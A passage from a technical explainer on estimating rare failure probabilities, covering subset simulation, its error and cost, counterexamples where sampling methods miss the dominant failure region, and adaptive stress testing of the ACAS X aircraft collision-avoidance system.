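3. Start a Markov chain from each of these hundred. Each chain makes nine random moves, and it accepts a move only if the drift stays at or above the level. The starts and the moves together make 1,000 ground motions.
4. Set the next level at the drift that the top hundred of these reach, and return to step 3 with them as the new starts.
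5. Stop when at least a hundred of the 1,000 reach the failure limit. The estimate is 0.1 for each level passed, multiplied by the fraction of the last 1,000 that fail.

For the oscillator with a limit of 7.05 cm, the levels would be about 3.6, 4.2, 4.7, 5.2, 5.6, 6.0, 6.4 and 6.7 cm. About a hundred of the last 1,000 motions would fail, so the estimated failure probability would be 0.1⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹.

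The run also estimates the probability at every intermediate drift. The estimate at 4.7 cm can be checked against a plain run of 100,000 samples, which can measure that probability to within about 10%. A mismatch would expose a mistake early, but the check does not prove that the later factors are right.

Subset simulation uses no importance weights, so weight dispersion does not arise. At each stage it targets the base distribution conditioned on reaching that stage's level. At the last stage this is the perfect proposal described earlier, which keeps all failures in their natural proportions, so the final samples show what likely failures look like. In *Subset simulation and its application to seismic risk based on dynamic analysis*, Au and Beck (2003) used such samples to study the probable scenarios when linear and hysteretic structures fail in earthquakes.

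### How the chains work

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each new state depends only on the one before it. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses a rule for moving under which, if one state follows a desired distribution, called the target, so does the next. The best-known rule, the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a random change to the current state and compares the target density at the current and proposed states. If the density is higher at the proposed state, the chain moves there. If it is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Otherwise the chain stays, and the current state enters the sample again.

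This rule preserves the target because moves between any two states balance. If state u has twice the density of state v, the rule accepts every proposed move from v to u but only half of those from u to v. A population spread according to the target has twice as many members near u as near v, so equal numbers move in each direction and the proportions stay the same. Papaioannou and colleagues call this property reversibility.

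The target density in subset simulation is the base density divided by the probability of reaching the level, and zero below the level. That probability is unknown, but it cancels from the ratio of the target densities at the current and proposed ground motions. The acceptance rule therefore has two tests. The first compares the base densities of the two motions. The second simulates the building under the proposed motion and rejects the motion if the drift is below the level. This simulation takes almost all of the computing time.

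In most applications a Markov chain starts at an arbitrary place, and the analyst discards its early states, the burn-in, because they do not yet follow the target distribution. Papaioannou and colleagues explain that subset simulation can skip this step because the survivors that start the chains already follow the base distribution conditioned on reaching the level, so every later state does too. This property is called "perfect sampling", but the name is somewhat too strong, because the states in a chain resemble one another and a hundred survivors may leave out a whole type of failure.

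### Keeping acceptance workable with many variables

The Metropolis rule breaks down if it proposes a change to all 1,500 numbers and then accepts or rejects them together. Papaioannou and colleagues derive a formula for the loss in the case where the change adds an independent standard normal number to every variable. Random changes tend to make a long list of normal numbers larger overall, and the base density falls steeply as they grow. Averaged over starting states drawn from the base distribution, the chance of passing just the first test is:

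| Number of variables | Chance that the joint proposal passes the density test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | about 1 in 400,000 |
| 1,500 | about 10⁻⁷⁴ |

Shrinking the changes raises the acceptance rate, but the chain then barely moves. With 1,500 variables, a change of about 0.06 standard deviations per variable brings acceptance back to 23%. A chain then needs on the order of a thousand moves to reach a substantially different ground motion, but each chain in subset simulation makes only nine moves.

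Au and Beck solved this by applying the density test to each variable separately. For each of the 1,500 numbers, the algorithm proposes a change and keeps or discards it according to that number's own density ratio. About 70% of the numbers change. The algorithm then simulates the building under the resulting ground motion. If the drift is still at or above the level, the chain moves to the new ground motion; otherwise it keeps the old one. The procedure is valid because the variables are independent under the base distribution, so a rule that preserves each variable's distribution also preserves the joint distribution. Each move still requires only one building simulation, however many variables there are. *Rare event simulation in finite-infinite dimensional space* (Au and Patelli, 2016) describes this kind of component-by-component sampling as the conventional choice.

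For standard normal variables, an even simpler move always passes the density test. It multiplies the current value by a constant a between 0 and 1, then adds √(1 − a²) times a fresh standard normal number, so the result is again standard normal. Papaioannou and colleagues proposed a sampler for standard normal variables that is simpler than earlier ones and equally accurate. They also proposed a variant that adjusts the size of its moves as it runs, which improved accuracy without extra simulations.

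Proposals that fall below the level are still rejected, so the size of the moves has to be a compromise. The single normal variable from the previous section exceeds a level of 5.61 with probability 10⁻⁸. At that level, a proposed value stays above the level about 35% of the time with a = 0.95, but only about 5% of the time with a = 0.8. Small moves produce samples that closely resemble their predecessors, while large moves are often rejected, and each rejection repeats the previous sample exactly. Either way, the thousand samples at a level carry less information than a thousand independent ones would.

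### The cost of one in a billion

At p = 10⁻⁹ with 1,000 samples per level, the first level takes 1,000 runs. Each of the other eight levels reuses 100 samples kept from the previous level and needs 900 new runs, so the total is 1,000 + 8 × 900 = 8,200 runs.

To estimate the accuracy, suppose first that the samples at each level are independent. Estimating a fraction of 0.1 from 1,000 samples has a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. Multiplying independent estimates approximately adds their squared relative errors, so nine levels give 0.081. Taking the square root gives a relative error of about 28%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 12 billion runs to match that accuracy.

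Correlation within the chains makes the error larger. Papaioannou and colleagues give the factor by which it multiplies the variance at a level. For chains of ten states it is

1 + γ, where γ = 2 × [0.9ρ(1) + 0.8ρ(2) + … + 0.1ρ(9)]

Here ρ(k) is the correlation between two states k moves apart, counting each state as 1 if it reaches the next level and 0 if it does not. If the correlation is about 0.7 between neighbors and shrinks by the same factor with each further move, the variance roughly quadruples. Applying this to every level doubles the relative error to about 57%. The first level has no chains, and correcting only the other levels gives 54%. If the chains never moved, the variance would increase tenfold, because each chain would count as a single sample.

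An error of 57% is often acceptable for an event this rare, because an engineer can still tell whether the failure probability is nearer to 10⁻⁹ or to 10⁻⁷. A tighter estimate requires more samples at each level.

The squared relative error is proportional to M/N, where M is the number of levels and N is the number of samples per level. To keep the error fixed, N must grow in proportion to M, so the total number of runs, roughly N × M, grows as M². Since each level contributes the same factor to the failure probability p, M is proportional to log(1/p), and the number of runs grows as the square of log(1/p). With a factor of 1/10 per level, going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes nine levels instead of six and requires (9/6)² = 2.25 times as many runs, while plain Monte Carlo would require a thousand times as many.

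| Failure probability | Runs with 1,000 per level | Relative error, independent samples | Relative error, variance quadrupled | Runs for 10% error, independent samples | Runs for 10% error, variance quadrupled | Plain runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,800 | 16% | 33% | 7,600 | 30,000 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5,500 | 23% | 46% | 30,000 | 119,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8,200 | 28% | 57% | 66,000 | 266,000 | 10¹¹ |
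| 10⁻¹² | 10,900 | 33% | 66% | 118,000 | 471,000 | 10¹⁴ |

The law holds only if the chains work as well at the ninth level as at the second. If the moves become less effective near failure, later levels need more samples or longer chains, and the amount of computation grows faster than the law predicts. The saving in computation is also modest for failures that are not very rare, only about a factor of three at a failure probability of 10⁻³ with correlated chains.

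The errors at different levels may not be independent either, since the survivors of one level start the chains of the next. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that adding the squares of the errors usually understates the true error, although the result has been adequate in several applications. OpenTURNS gives an upper bound that assumes the errors are fully correlated, so that the relative errors add directly, and nine levels at 9.5% each give 85% instead of 28%. Repeating the whole run several times and looking at the spread is a more dependable check. The estimate also has a slight bias, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/N and is negligible compared with the random error.

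For the single normal variable with a threshold of 6, subset simulation is clearly worse than the cross-entropy method, which needed four rounds and 5,000 samples to reach an error of about 8%. The cross-entropy method moves the center of its proposal past each level, so its next batch of samples reaches much further. Subset simulation samples from the part of the base distribution above the level. Most of these samples lie just over the level, and each stage can only reach events rarer by the chosen factor of ten. According to OpenTURNS, subset simulation can also need more samples than other forms of importance sampling. Subset simulation has the advantage when no simple family of distributions fits the failures.

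### Discarding one sample at a time

Keeping the top tenth of samples is a convention that Au and Beck suggested. Papaioannou and colleagues cite later work which found that any share from 10% to 30% is about equally efficient. A larger share means more levels, but we can estimate each one more accurately. At the limit, the algorithm discards only the sample farthest from failure at each step, which is a form of adaptive multilevel splitting. OpenTURNS lists it as the Last Particle Algorithm, from a 2011 paper by Arnaud Guyader, Nicolas Hengartner and Eric Matzner-Lober.

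The algorithm begins with N samples from the base distribution. At each step it removes the one with the lowest score and replaces it with a new sample from the base distribution conditioned on a higher score. It stops when all N samples have reached the failure threshold. Each removal takes away a fraction 1/N of the population, so after K removals the estimate is

estimate of p = (1 − 1/N)^K

This algorithm's behavior can be solved exactly in the ideal case, where the score is continuous and every replacement is a perfect, independent draw from the conditional distribution. A sample's progress is measured by its depth, ln(1/q), where q is the probability that an ordinary sample scores higher. A sample at the edge of the top tenth has a depth of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the failure threshold has a depth of ln(1/p), which is 20.7 for a failure probability p of one in a billion. The chance that an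 ordinary sample is deeper than d is e^(−d), so the depths of ordinary samples follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

The lowest of N such depths is 1/N on average. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so the remaining samples and the replacement are spread above the removed sample exactly as the original N were spread above zero. Each step therefore advances the lowest depth by another 1/N on average, independently of the steps before. The number of steps K needed to pass the depth of ln(1/p) follows a Poisson distribution, the distribution of a count of independent random arrivals, with

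average number of steps = N × ln(1/p)

From this distribution it follows that the average of the estimate is exactly p, and that

squared relative error = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N

With 1,000 samples and p = 10⁻⁹, the algorithm takes about 20,700 steps on average, and the relative error is about 14%. With 378 samples, it takes about 7,800 steps, or roughly 8,200 runs including the initial draws, and the error is 24%. Keeping the top tenth gave an error of 28% for the same number of runs under the same ideal assumptions. The number of steps is N × ln(1/p), where N is the number of samples, and a fixed error requires N to be proportional to ln(1/p), so the number of steps grows as the square of ln(1/p). A 10% error at one in a billion takes about 45,000 runs.

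That small gain in accuracy can require much more time. *Subset Simulation and Interpolation* (Blandfort, 2021) reports that a single analysis of a complex structure can take hours or days. If it takes one hour and the engineer has a hundred computers, the version that keeps the top tenth finishes its 8,200 runs in 82 hours, because all hundred chains can advance at once. The version that removes one sample at a time has to make its 7,800 replacements one after another, which would take almost eleven months. OpenTURNS cites a parallel version that Walter developed in 2015.

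### What real chains add

Perfect conditional draws are not available in practice, so a replacement usually begins as a copy of a surviving sample, and a Markov chain then moves it away from the original. If ten moves are enough to make the copy nearly independent, each replacement takes ten simulations, and the number of runs needed for a 10% error rises from 45,000 to about 430,000. Plain Monte Carlo would still need more than 200,000 times as many. If ten moves are too few, the population fills with near-copies, and the true error is larger than the formula gives.

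The chains in ordinary subset simulation are short enough for this to matter. In the normal example, with a = 0.95 and an acceptance rate of 35%, a chain accepts about three of its nine moves. At the end of the chain, a variable that doesn't affect the score would still have a correlation of about 0.85 with its starting value. This slows the population's exploration of different kinds of failure if the variable decides which kind develops at a later level, but does no harm if the variable never matters.

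Meanwhile, the number of separate starting points shrinks. If the hundred survivors at each level were a random tenth of the population, they would come from about 65 of the hundred chains, and those 65 would trace back to even fewer chains at the level before. After nine levels, the hundred or so failing ground motions would descend from only about twenty of the original thousand. Actual selection favors chains that started with high scores, which tends to reduce the number further. The final samples may be a good guide to the likely failures, but they are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent failures would be.

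Engineers have adopted the method widely despite these limits. Blandfort lists applications to nuclear and aerospace engineering, soil mechanics, nanoscale circuits, flight safety and the probability of asteroid impacts, and other researchers have used splitting on driving software and language models. Much of the appeal is that subset simulation needs only a score and a way to make small random changes. The engineer can treat the structural model as a black box, but may then have no independent way to judge whether the answer is reasonable. Blandfort and OpenTURNS cite counterexamples that Breitung published in 2019, including structures for which subset simulation systematically underestimates the failure probability.

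## Problems on which the methods miss the failure

The cross-entropy method and subset simulation both rank samples by score and build the next batch from the best ones. This works as long as the best-scoring samples lead toward the failures that account for most of the failure probability. On some very simple problems they don't, and both methods then return an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

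### A score that rises on the wrong side

In this example, x is again a single standard normal variable, and the system fails when x is above 6 or below −5. The right-hand failure has probability 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, as before. The left-hand failure has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is 99.7% of the total. The score equals x when x is positive. When x is negative, the score stays at 0 until x falls to −4.9, then rises steeply to the failure threshold of 6 at x = −5.

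A first batch of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none below −4.9, so the top tenth are the samples above 1.28, and the cross-entropy method proceeds as it did for the one-sided tail. Its estimate is about 10⁻⁹, with a measured relative error of about 8%. The true probability is 2.88 × 10⁻⁷, about 290 times larger.

The observed weights do not reveal this. The last proposal produces a value below −5 with probability 3 × 10⁻²⁹, and such a sample would have a weight of at least 4 × 10²¹. Counting these unseen samples, the relative error of the batch is about 2 × 10¹³ instead of 8%. The convergence proof for large batches does not help here either. With enough samples, the last update would put the mean at −5.15, but no computer could draw that many.

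Subset simulation fails in the same way. Its chains start above 1.28 and move a few tenths at a time, so they would have to cross the flat region to reach −4.9. They cannot, because the algorithm rejects every step into that region, where the score is below the level.

The two standard precautions, more samples at the early levels and several independent runs, help little here. Getting one sample on the left-hand slope above the first level takes about 2.3 million draws from the base distribution, while plain Monte Carlo would find an actual failure after about 3.5 million. Nearly all independent runs of 1,000 samples per level would give the same wrong answer, since only about one run in 2,300 would start with a sample on that slope.

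A plain run of ten million samples is a better check. It would contain about three failures on average, compared with 0.01 if the probability were 10⁻⁹. The number of plain samples needed to expose an underestimate depends on the true probability, so relatively few can expose a serious underestimate even when the reported probability is too small to measure by plain sampling.

One can also search without the score. If the samples come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, about 5% of them fall below −5, and 1,000 weighted samples estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 29%. The memory-cell search similarly placed points on a sphere around the nominal design. But spreading every variable requires many more samples when there are many variables, because each one that has no influence on failure multiplies the average squared weight by 2.2. Ten such variables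 multiply it by about 2,500.

The problem comes from the score, not the shape of the failure region. If the score on the left were 1 − x, the system would fail at exactly the same values of x, but the levels would guide the samples left. The method would then give an estimate of about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, missing only the 0.3% of the failure probability that lies on the right.

### Aiming at the likeliest failure

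A search can correctly identify the most likely failure and still produce a terrible proposal. One approach, based on large deviations theory (the mathematics of how fast the probabilities of extreme events shrink), is to shift the proposal towards the most likely way the event can happen. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that this can perform worse than plain Monte Carlo, with a variance that is very large or even infinite.

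Moving the left-hand boundary of the example from −5 to −6.5 shows how. The likeliest failures now lie just above 6, and the right side carries 96% of the failure probability, so a proposal with mean 6 seems the obvious choice. For failures on the left, though,

average of W² = exp(36) × Φ(−0.5) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵

where Φ(−0.5) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −0.5. Dividing by p² gives a squared relative error of about 10³³ for a single sample, compared with 10⁹ for plain Monte Carlo. If the base density fell off slowly enough on the left, the average would be infinite.

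Yet almost every batch from this proposal would give an estimate close to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, only 4% below the truth. The enormous variance comes from samples that nobody will ever draw. In the earlier version, with the boundary at −5, such unseen samples carried nearly all of the probability, and the observed weights looked just as steady. The variance is therefore an unreliable guide to the estimate a typical run will give. Choi and Glynn (2025) note in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that most research measures accuracy by variance, and they use large deviations theory to study how estimates behave under proposals that are not optimal.

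The usual way to address the problem Glasserman and Wang raised is to draw each sample from one of several proposal distributions and weight it by its base density divided by the average of the proposal densities. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, proved that certain mixtures of this kind are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they become as efficient as possible, in a precise sense, as the event becomes rarer. In the example with failures below −5 and above 6, 1,000 samples, half drawn around −5.19 and half around 6.16, give a relative error of 11%.

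That mixture works because its designer knows there are failures on both sides. A designer who doesn't know this can include the base distribution in the mixture. If a tenth of the samples come from it, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance is at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo. This prevents the extremely large variances, but it doesn't find the left-hand failures, because the hundred base samples in each batch of a thousand will almost never include one.

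### Breitung's counterexamples

Karl Breitung of the Technical University of Munich built a series of two-variable problems on which subset simulation goes astray. They appear in Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, the preprint of his 2019 article. In the simplest one, x and y are independent standard normal variables, and the system fails if x reaches 4 or y reaches 5. Failure through x is about 110 times as likely. The score is a safety margin that falls to zero at failure, equal to the smaller of two parts:

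margin in x = 0.85 − 0.1x up to x = 3.5, then 4 − x

margin in y = 2.3 − y up to y = 2, then 0.5 − 0.1y

Moving towards large x, the margin shrinks slowly at first and quickly near the end. Towards large y it does the opposite. The following probabilities come straight from the normal distribution:

| Margin | x needed | Probability | y needed | Probability | Share of cases at this level that come from x |
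|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 | 3.6 × 10⁻² | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| 0 (failure) | 4.0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% |

Among a hundred survivors at a margin of 0.3, an average of only about 0.5 have a large x. If none do, the chains would have to jump from large y to large x in a few small moves. They usually stay at large y, and the run's estimate is near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

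Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, ran subset simulation 10,000 times on this problem at each of several sample sizes. With 500 samples per level, the estimates averaged 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, but individual runs were typically wrong by a factor of about 80, and most were far too low. This error suggests that roughly four runs in five missed the main region. For the average to be nearly right, the remaining fifth must have been about five times too high on average, because a sample with large x that survives by chance counts for more than its share.

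The relative errors they report are striking when set beside those of plain Monte Carlo, which follow from 1/√(Np):

| Samples per level | Average number of runs | Relative error, subset simulation | Relative error, plain Monte Carlo with as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,386 | 407% | 362% |
| 500 | 4,527 | 290% | 263% |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 192% | 193% |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 92% | 103% |

On this problem, the levels in subset simulation don't reduce the number of runs needed. Plain Monte Carlo with 4,527 runs would usually produce no failures and an estimate of zero, so the engineer would at least know that more runs were needed. Subset simulation usually gives a nonzero estimate that is a hundred times too small.

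Independent runs are much more useful here than in the one-variable problem. If four runs in five miss the main region, the chance that ten runs all miss it is about 11%. Otherwise, at least one answer will be hundreds of times larger than the rest. The engineer must then use the average rather than the median, and must not discard the large result as an outlier. Increasing the number of samples per level to 4,000 also helps, reducing the typical error from a factor of 80 to a factor of 5.

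Breitung agrees that enough samples would solve all of his examples, but he objects that a user who runs only subset simulation can't tell when more are necessary. A 2014 textbook by Au and Wang suggests looking for kinks in the curve of probability against threshold, but Breitung argues that this curve generally can't reveal the geometry behind his other examples. He recommends using subset simulation only when some other method can confirm the result, and he prefers methods that search directly for the most likely failure points from several starting places. Blandfort points out that these direct searches give wrong results for some strongly curved failure boundaries and have trouble when there are several likely failure points. He proposes a variant of subset simulation that deliberately alters the geometry of the problem and interpolates between the results, and he reports correct answers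 in cases where ordinary subset simulation systematically fails.

Breitung also argues that rewriting the score can change the answer even if the failure region stays the same. In his example, a system fails if one variable exceeds 5 or another falls below −4. He reports an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with a linear score for each variable, and 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ after replacing the second variable's score with an S-shaped curve. The formula he prints should not have this effect, because its S-shaped part never exceeds 0.5. That part therefore determines the combined margin almost everywhere, and the search moves towards the likelier failure. His general claim is still correct, as the one-variable problem shows. *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, by Yang, Cao, Au and colleagues, revisits the issue and proposes an improvement for systems whose component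 scores may be linear, exponential or scaled.

Missing a failure region does not always bias the estimate. In another of Breitung's examples, failure occurs when the product of two normal variables has an absolute value of at least 15, which gives four equally likely failure regions. In fifty runs, subset simulation found all four regions nine times, three 29 times, two 11 times and only one once. Breitung expected this to bias the estimate downwards. Kanjilal and Bect ran a version with a threshold of 12 and found no such bias. With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the reference value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The regions are mirror images, so the same fraction of samples passes each level in all of them, and the method can estimate the total probability from samples in only some of the regions. But an engineer who fixed only the failures in the final sample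 would still leave whole regions untouched.

### Keeping several regions in play

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the space into bins, each a set of directions from the nominal design, and give each bin its own level. This preserves the best samples in a bin where the margin shrinks slowly at first, even though samples in other bins have smaller margins. When a dividing line put the two failure directions of the x–y problem in separate bins, the relative error with 500 samples per level was 133% instead of 290%, and the typical error fell from a factor of 80 to a factor of 3.

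The choice of bins strongly affects the error. When they split the plane so that the main failure region shared a bin with half of the smaller one, the typical error was again a factor of nearly 80. Experts may know enough about a system to choose well. Using one bin for each combination of signs, the obvious default, would require more than a billion bins with 30 variables. On the problem with four equal regions, where bins were unnecessary, the method still found every region with them, but the estimate was somewhat less accurate because the same samples had to determine four levels instead of one.

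*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines levels with a mixture of normal proposals in a method called subset adaptive importance sampling. In each round, the method keeps the best samples from every proposal, pools them to set the next level, and assigns each sample to the proposal that gives it the highest density. It then refits each proposal with the weighted cross-entropy update. Because every proposal contributes its own best samples, samples from one promising region are less likely to displace those from other regions.

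One test has four failure regions and a failure probability of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The new method's error was 4.5% with four proposals and 200 samples from each per round, but 34% with two proposals, so the user needs some idea of how many regions to expect. An older mixture method converged to only two of the regions and had errors of several hundred per cent. In another test, with 80 variables and a true probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, the new method gave 2.13 × 10⁻⁴, while a version of subset simulation with a single proposal gave 5.56 × 10⁻¹².

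Helal and Elvira claim accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, a range in which they could check every answer with 10¹⁰ plain samples. Their tests do not show how the method performs at 10⁻⁹. In the one-variable problem with the flat score, its success would also depend on where a proposal happened to start. A proposal that started near −5 would find the left-hand failures, but one that started at −2 would have no rising score to follow.

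### A lock with thirty digits

A combination lock is the most extreme case of flatness. Suppose a lock has 30 binary digits and one correct code, and the "failure" is the lock opening. A random guess causes this failure with probability 1/2³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion.

Suppose first that the lock displays the number of correct digits. A searcher can start with all zeros, flip one digit at a time, and keep only the flips that raise the score. Each flip settles one digit, so the lock opens within 31 tries. In an example from De Boer and colleagues, the cross-entropy optimizer found a hidden string of ten digits in 150 guesses, but they remark that eleven guesses fixed in advance would have been enough to work it out.

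Now suppose that the lock shows only whether it is open or shut. Every wrong guess gets the same response, so any strategy amounts to a list of codes fixed in advance. The right code is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, so the search takes about 537 million tries on average even if it never repeats a guess. Plain Monte Carlo, which can repeat guesses, takes twice as many. A random guess has a one in 1.07 billion chance of opening either version of the lock, so rarity alone does not determine how many tries the search takes.

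None of the remedies can reduce the number of guesses needed. Nothing indicates which codes a mixture of proposals should favor, and independent runs only add guesses. Every wrong code gets the same score, so there are no intermediate levels at which extra samples could help, and subset adaptive importance sampling has no best samples to keep.

A search can succeed with only a yes-or-no result if other useful information is available. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of information that a method can use: the geometry of the inputs, their probability density, and the output of the system. The memory-cell search had only pass or fail as its output, but geometry and density guided it. With the lock, all codes are equally probable and a near miss gives the same result as any other wrong code, so neither geometry nor density can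 replace the score.

Most practical scores lie somewhere between these two locks. Suppose the digits come in equal blocks, and the lock displays only how many whole blocks are correct. The searcher can then try every setting of one block while leaving the others alone:

| Digits per block | Number of blocks | Average number of tries, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
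| 15 | 2 | 33,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 537 million |

The score doesn't guide the search within a block, so the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the size of the block but only in proportion to the number of blocks. A score with just one intermediate step, which confirms the first half of the code once it is correct, cuts the number of trials by a factor of about 16,000.

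## Adaptive stress testing of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

When a failure develops over time, a search can choose disturbances step by step and learn which early ones lead towards failure. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The method looks for the most likely failure and doesn't estimate how probable failure is. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it.

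### Near mid-air collisions

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system as the last safeguard, after flight planning and air traffic control. Since the 1990s this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. ACAS X, its designated successor, looks up the best advice in a table that engineers computed in advance. The computation gives collisions a large penalty and alerts smaller ones, so that the system doesn't warn pilots needlessly (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

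Both systems typically issue advisories 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. An advisory might tell the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system can later strengthen or reverse it. Two equipped aircraft exchange messages so that they don't both climb or both descend.

The failure testers look for is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same moment. An NMAC is a proxy for a real collision that lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

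No design can remove the risk, because sensors make errors, pilots take time to respond, and a system that warned early enough for every conceivable maneuver would issue too many alerts. The developers therefore wanted to know which encounters still ended in an NMAC and how plausible those encounters were.

### A long sequence and a sealed program

A simulated encounter lasts up to 50 one-second steps. At every step, a statistical model of pilot behavior supplies a forward acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate for each aircraft, so an encounter between two aircraft needs up to 300 random numbers. The effect of each number depends on what came before, because ACAS X responds to the aircraft's movements and the pilots respond to ACAS X. A turn that is harmless ten seconds into the encounter may be dangerous just after an advisory.

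The testers had to treat ACAS X as a black box because the FAA supplied it as a compiled program. They could start the program and advance it one step at a time, but they could not read or set the internal state it keeps between steps, so a search could not save a promising state and resume from it. Other researchers had checked ACAS X exhaustively with formal methods, which prove properties of a mathematical model, but those methods scale badly and the models they used were simplified.

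### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the encounter as a sequence of decisions. At each step the search chooses a disturbance x, here the pilots' commands for the next second, and the simulator moves from its current state s to the next one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as

- ln p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p is the base density of the disturbance in that state
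- R_E, a fixed bonus of zero or more, if the encounter ends in failure
- −d if it ends without failure, where d is the miss distance, the separation of the aircraft at their closest point

The total for one encounter is therefore

total reward = sum of ln p(x | s) over all steps + (R_E if it fails, −d if it does not)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the first part is the logarithm of the density of the whole sequence. Because the logarithm increases with density and all failing sequences get the same bonus, the failing sequence with the highest total is the most likely failure.

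Suppose two failing sequences have ten steps each, with made-up probabilities. In the first, every step has a probability of 0.5. In the second, nine steps have a probability of 0.6 and the last has a probability of 0.01. The logarithms of the probabilities sum to −6.9 for the first sequence and −9.2 for the second, so the first scores higher, and it is about ten times as likely. One very improbable maneuver can therefore make a whole sequence less likely, even if every other step is more likely.

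The miss distance lets the score distinguish near misses from encounters in which the aircraft stay far apart. The original 2015 reward was minus infinity for every encounter without a failure, and Lee and colleagues found that the algorithm was then "largely just using Monte Carlo" to look for failures. Replacing minus infinity with a penalty that shrinks as the aircraft come closer guided the search toward failures.

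This puts distance and probability on one scale. If d is in feet, bringing the aircraft one foot closer is worth as much as making the sequence e ≈ 2.7 times more likely. An encounter without an NMAC has a miss distance of at least 100 feet, so even with no bonus, a failure outranks it unless the encounter without an NMAC is more than e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an alternative that avoids trading distance against probability. The search uses only closeness until a sequence fails, and uses likelihood only to compare failures.

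Miss distance is also a slightly imperfect guide to an NMAC. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 400 feet apart are in an NMAC, but two aircraft with one 150 feet directly above the other are not, even though they are closer. The mismatch does little harm because the simulator checks for an NMAC separately.

### Tree search over random seeds

The search controls the pilots' commands indirectly, by choosing a seed at each step. A seed is the starting number for the formula that generates a computer's random numbers, and it determines the entire sequence. The simulator uses the seed to draw the commands from the base distribution and returns their density. The same seed in the same state always gives the same result, so the search can return to an earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there, without access to the hidden state.

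A drawback of seeds is that adjacent ones, such as 1000 and 1001, give unrelated commands, so the search cannot slightly tighten a promising turn, as the chains in subset simulation can. It can only draw more commands and build on the good ones.

Monte Carlo tree search selects which sequences of seeds to extend. The tree records the sequences tried so far, and each branch is a seed.

1. Start at the root of the tree, which is the beginning of the encounter.
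2. At a point that the search has visited N times, draw a new seed if the number already tried there is below 0.5 × N^0.85. This allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 180 after 1,000.
3. Otherwise, choose the existing seed with the highest value of Q + 100 × √(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward that has followed that seed and n is the number of times the search has chosen it.
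4. Advance the simulator by one second and repeat from step 2 until the encounter reaches a point outside the tree.
5. Add that point to the tree, then finish the encounter with random seeds.
6. Use the rewards to update Q for every seed chosen in the tree. If the total is the highest so far, save the whole sequence of seeds.

The square-root term in step 3 keeps the search from settling on one seed too early. After 100 visits, a seed tried 4 times gets a bonus of about 107, while a seed tried 25 times gets about 43. The search then chooses the less-tried seed even if its average reward is up to 64 points lower, equivalent to 64 feet of miss distance.

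Step 2 prevents the opposite problem, in which the search draws a new seed every time. There are so many seeds that it would never return to any of them, and would gather no information about what follows. Step 6 saves the sequence because the best encounter often occurs during the random finish, which the tree does not record. Engineers can replay the saved seeds to reproduce the encounter exactly and examine it second by second.

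Q is an average, so a seed with one dangerous continuation and many harmless ones looks unpromising. According to Lee and colleagues, this type of search converges to the best sequence as the number of iterations grows without limit, but a real search stops long before that.

### Two and three aircraft

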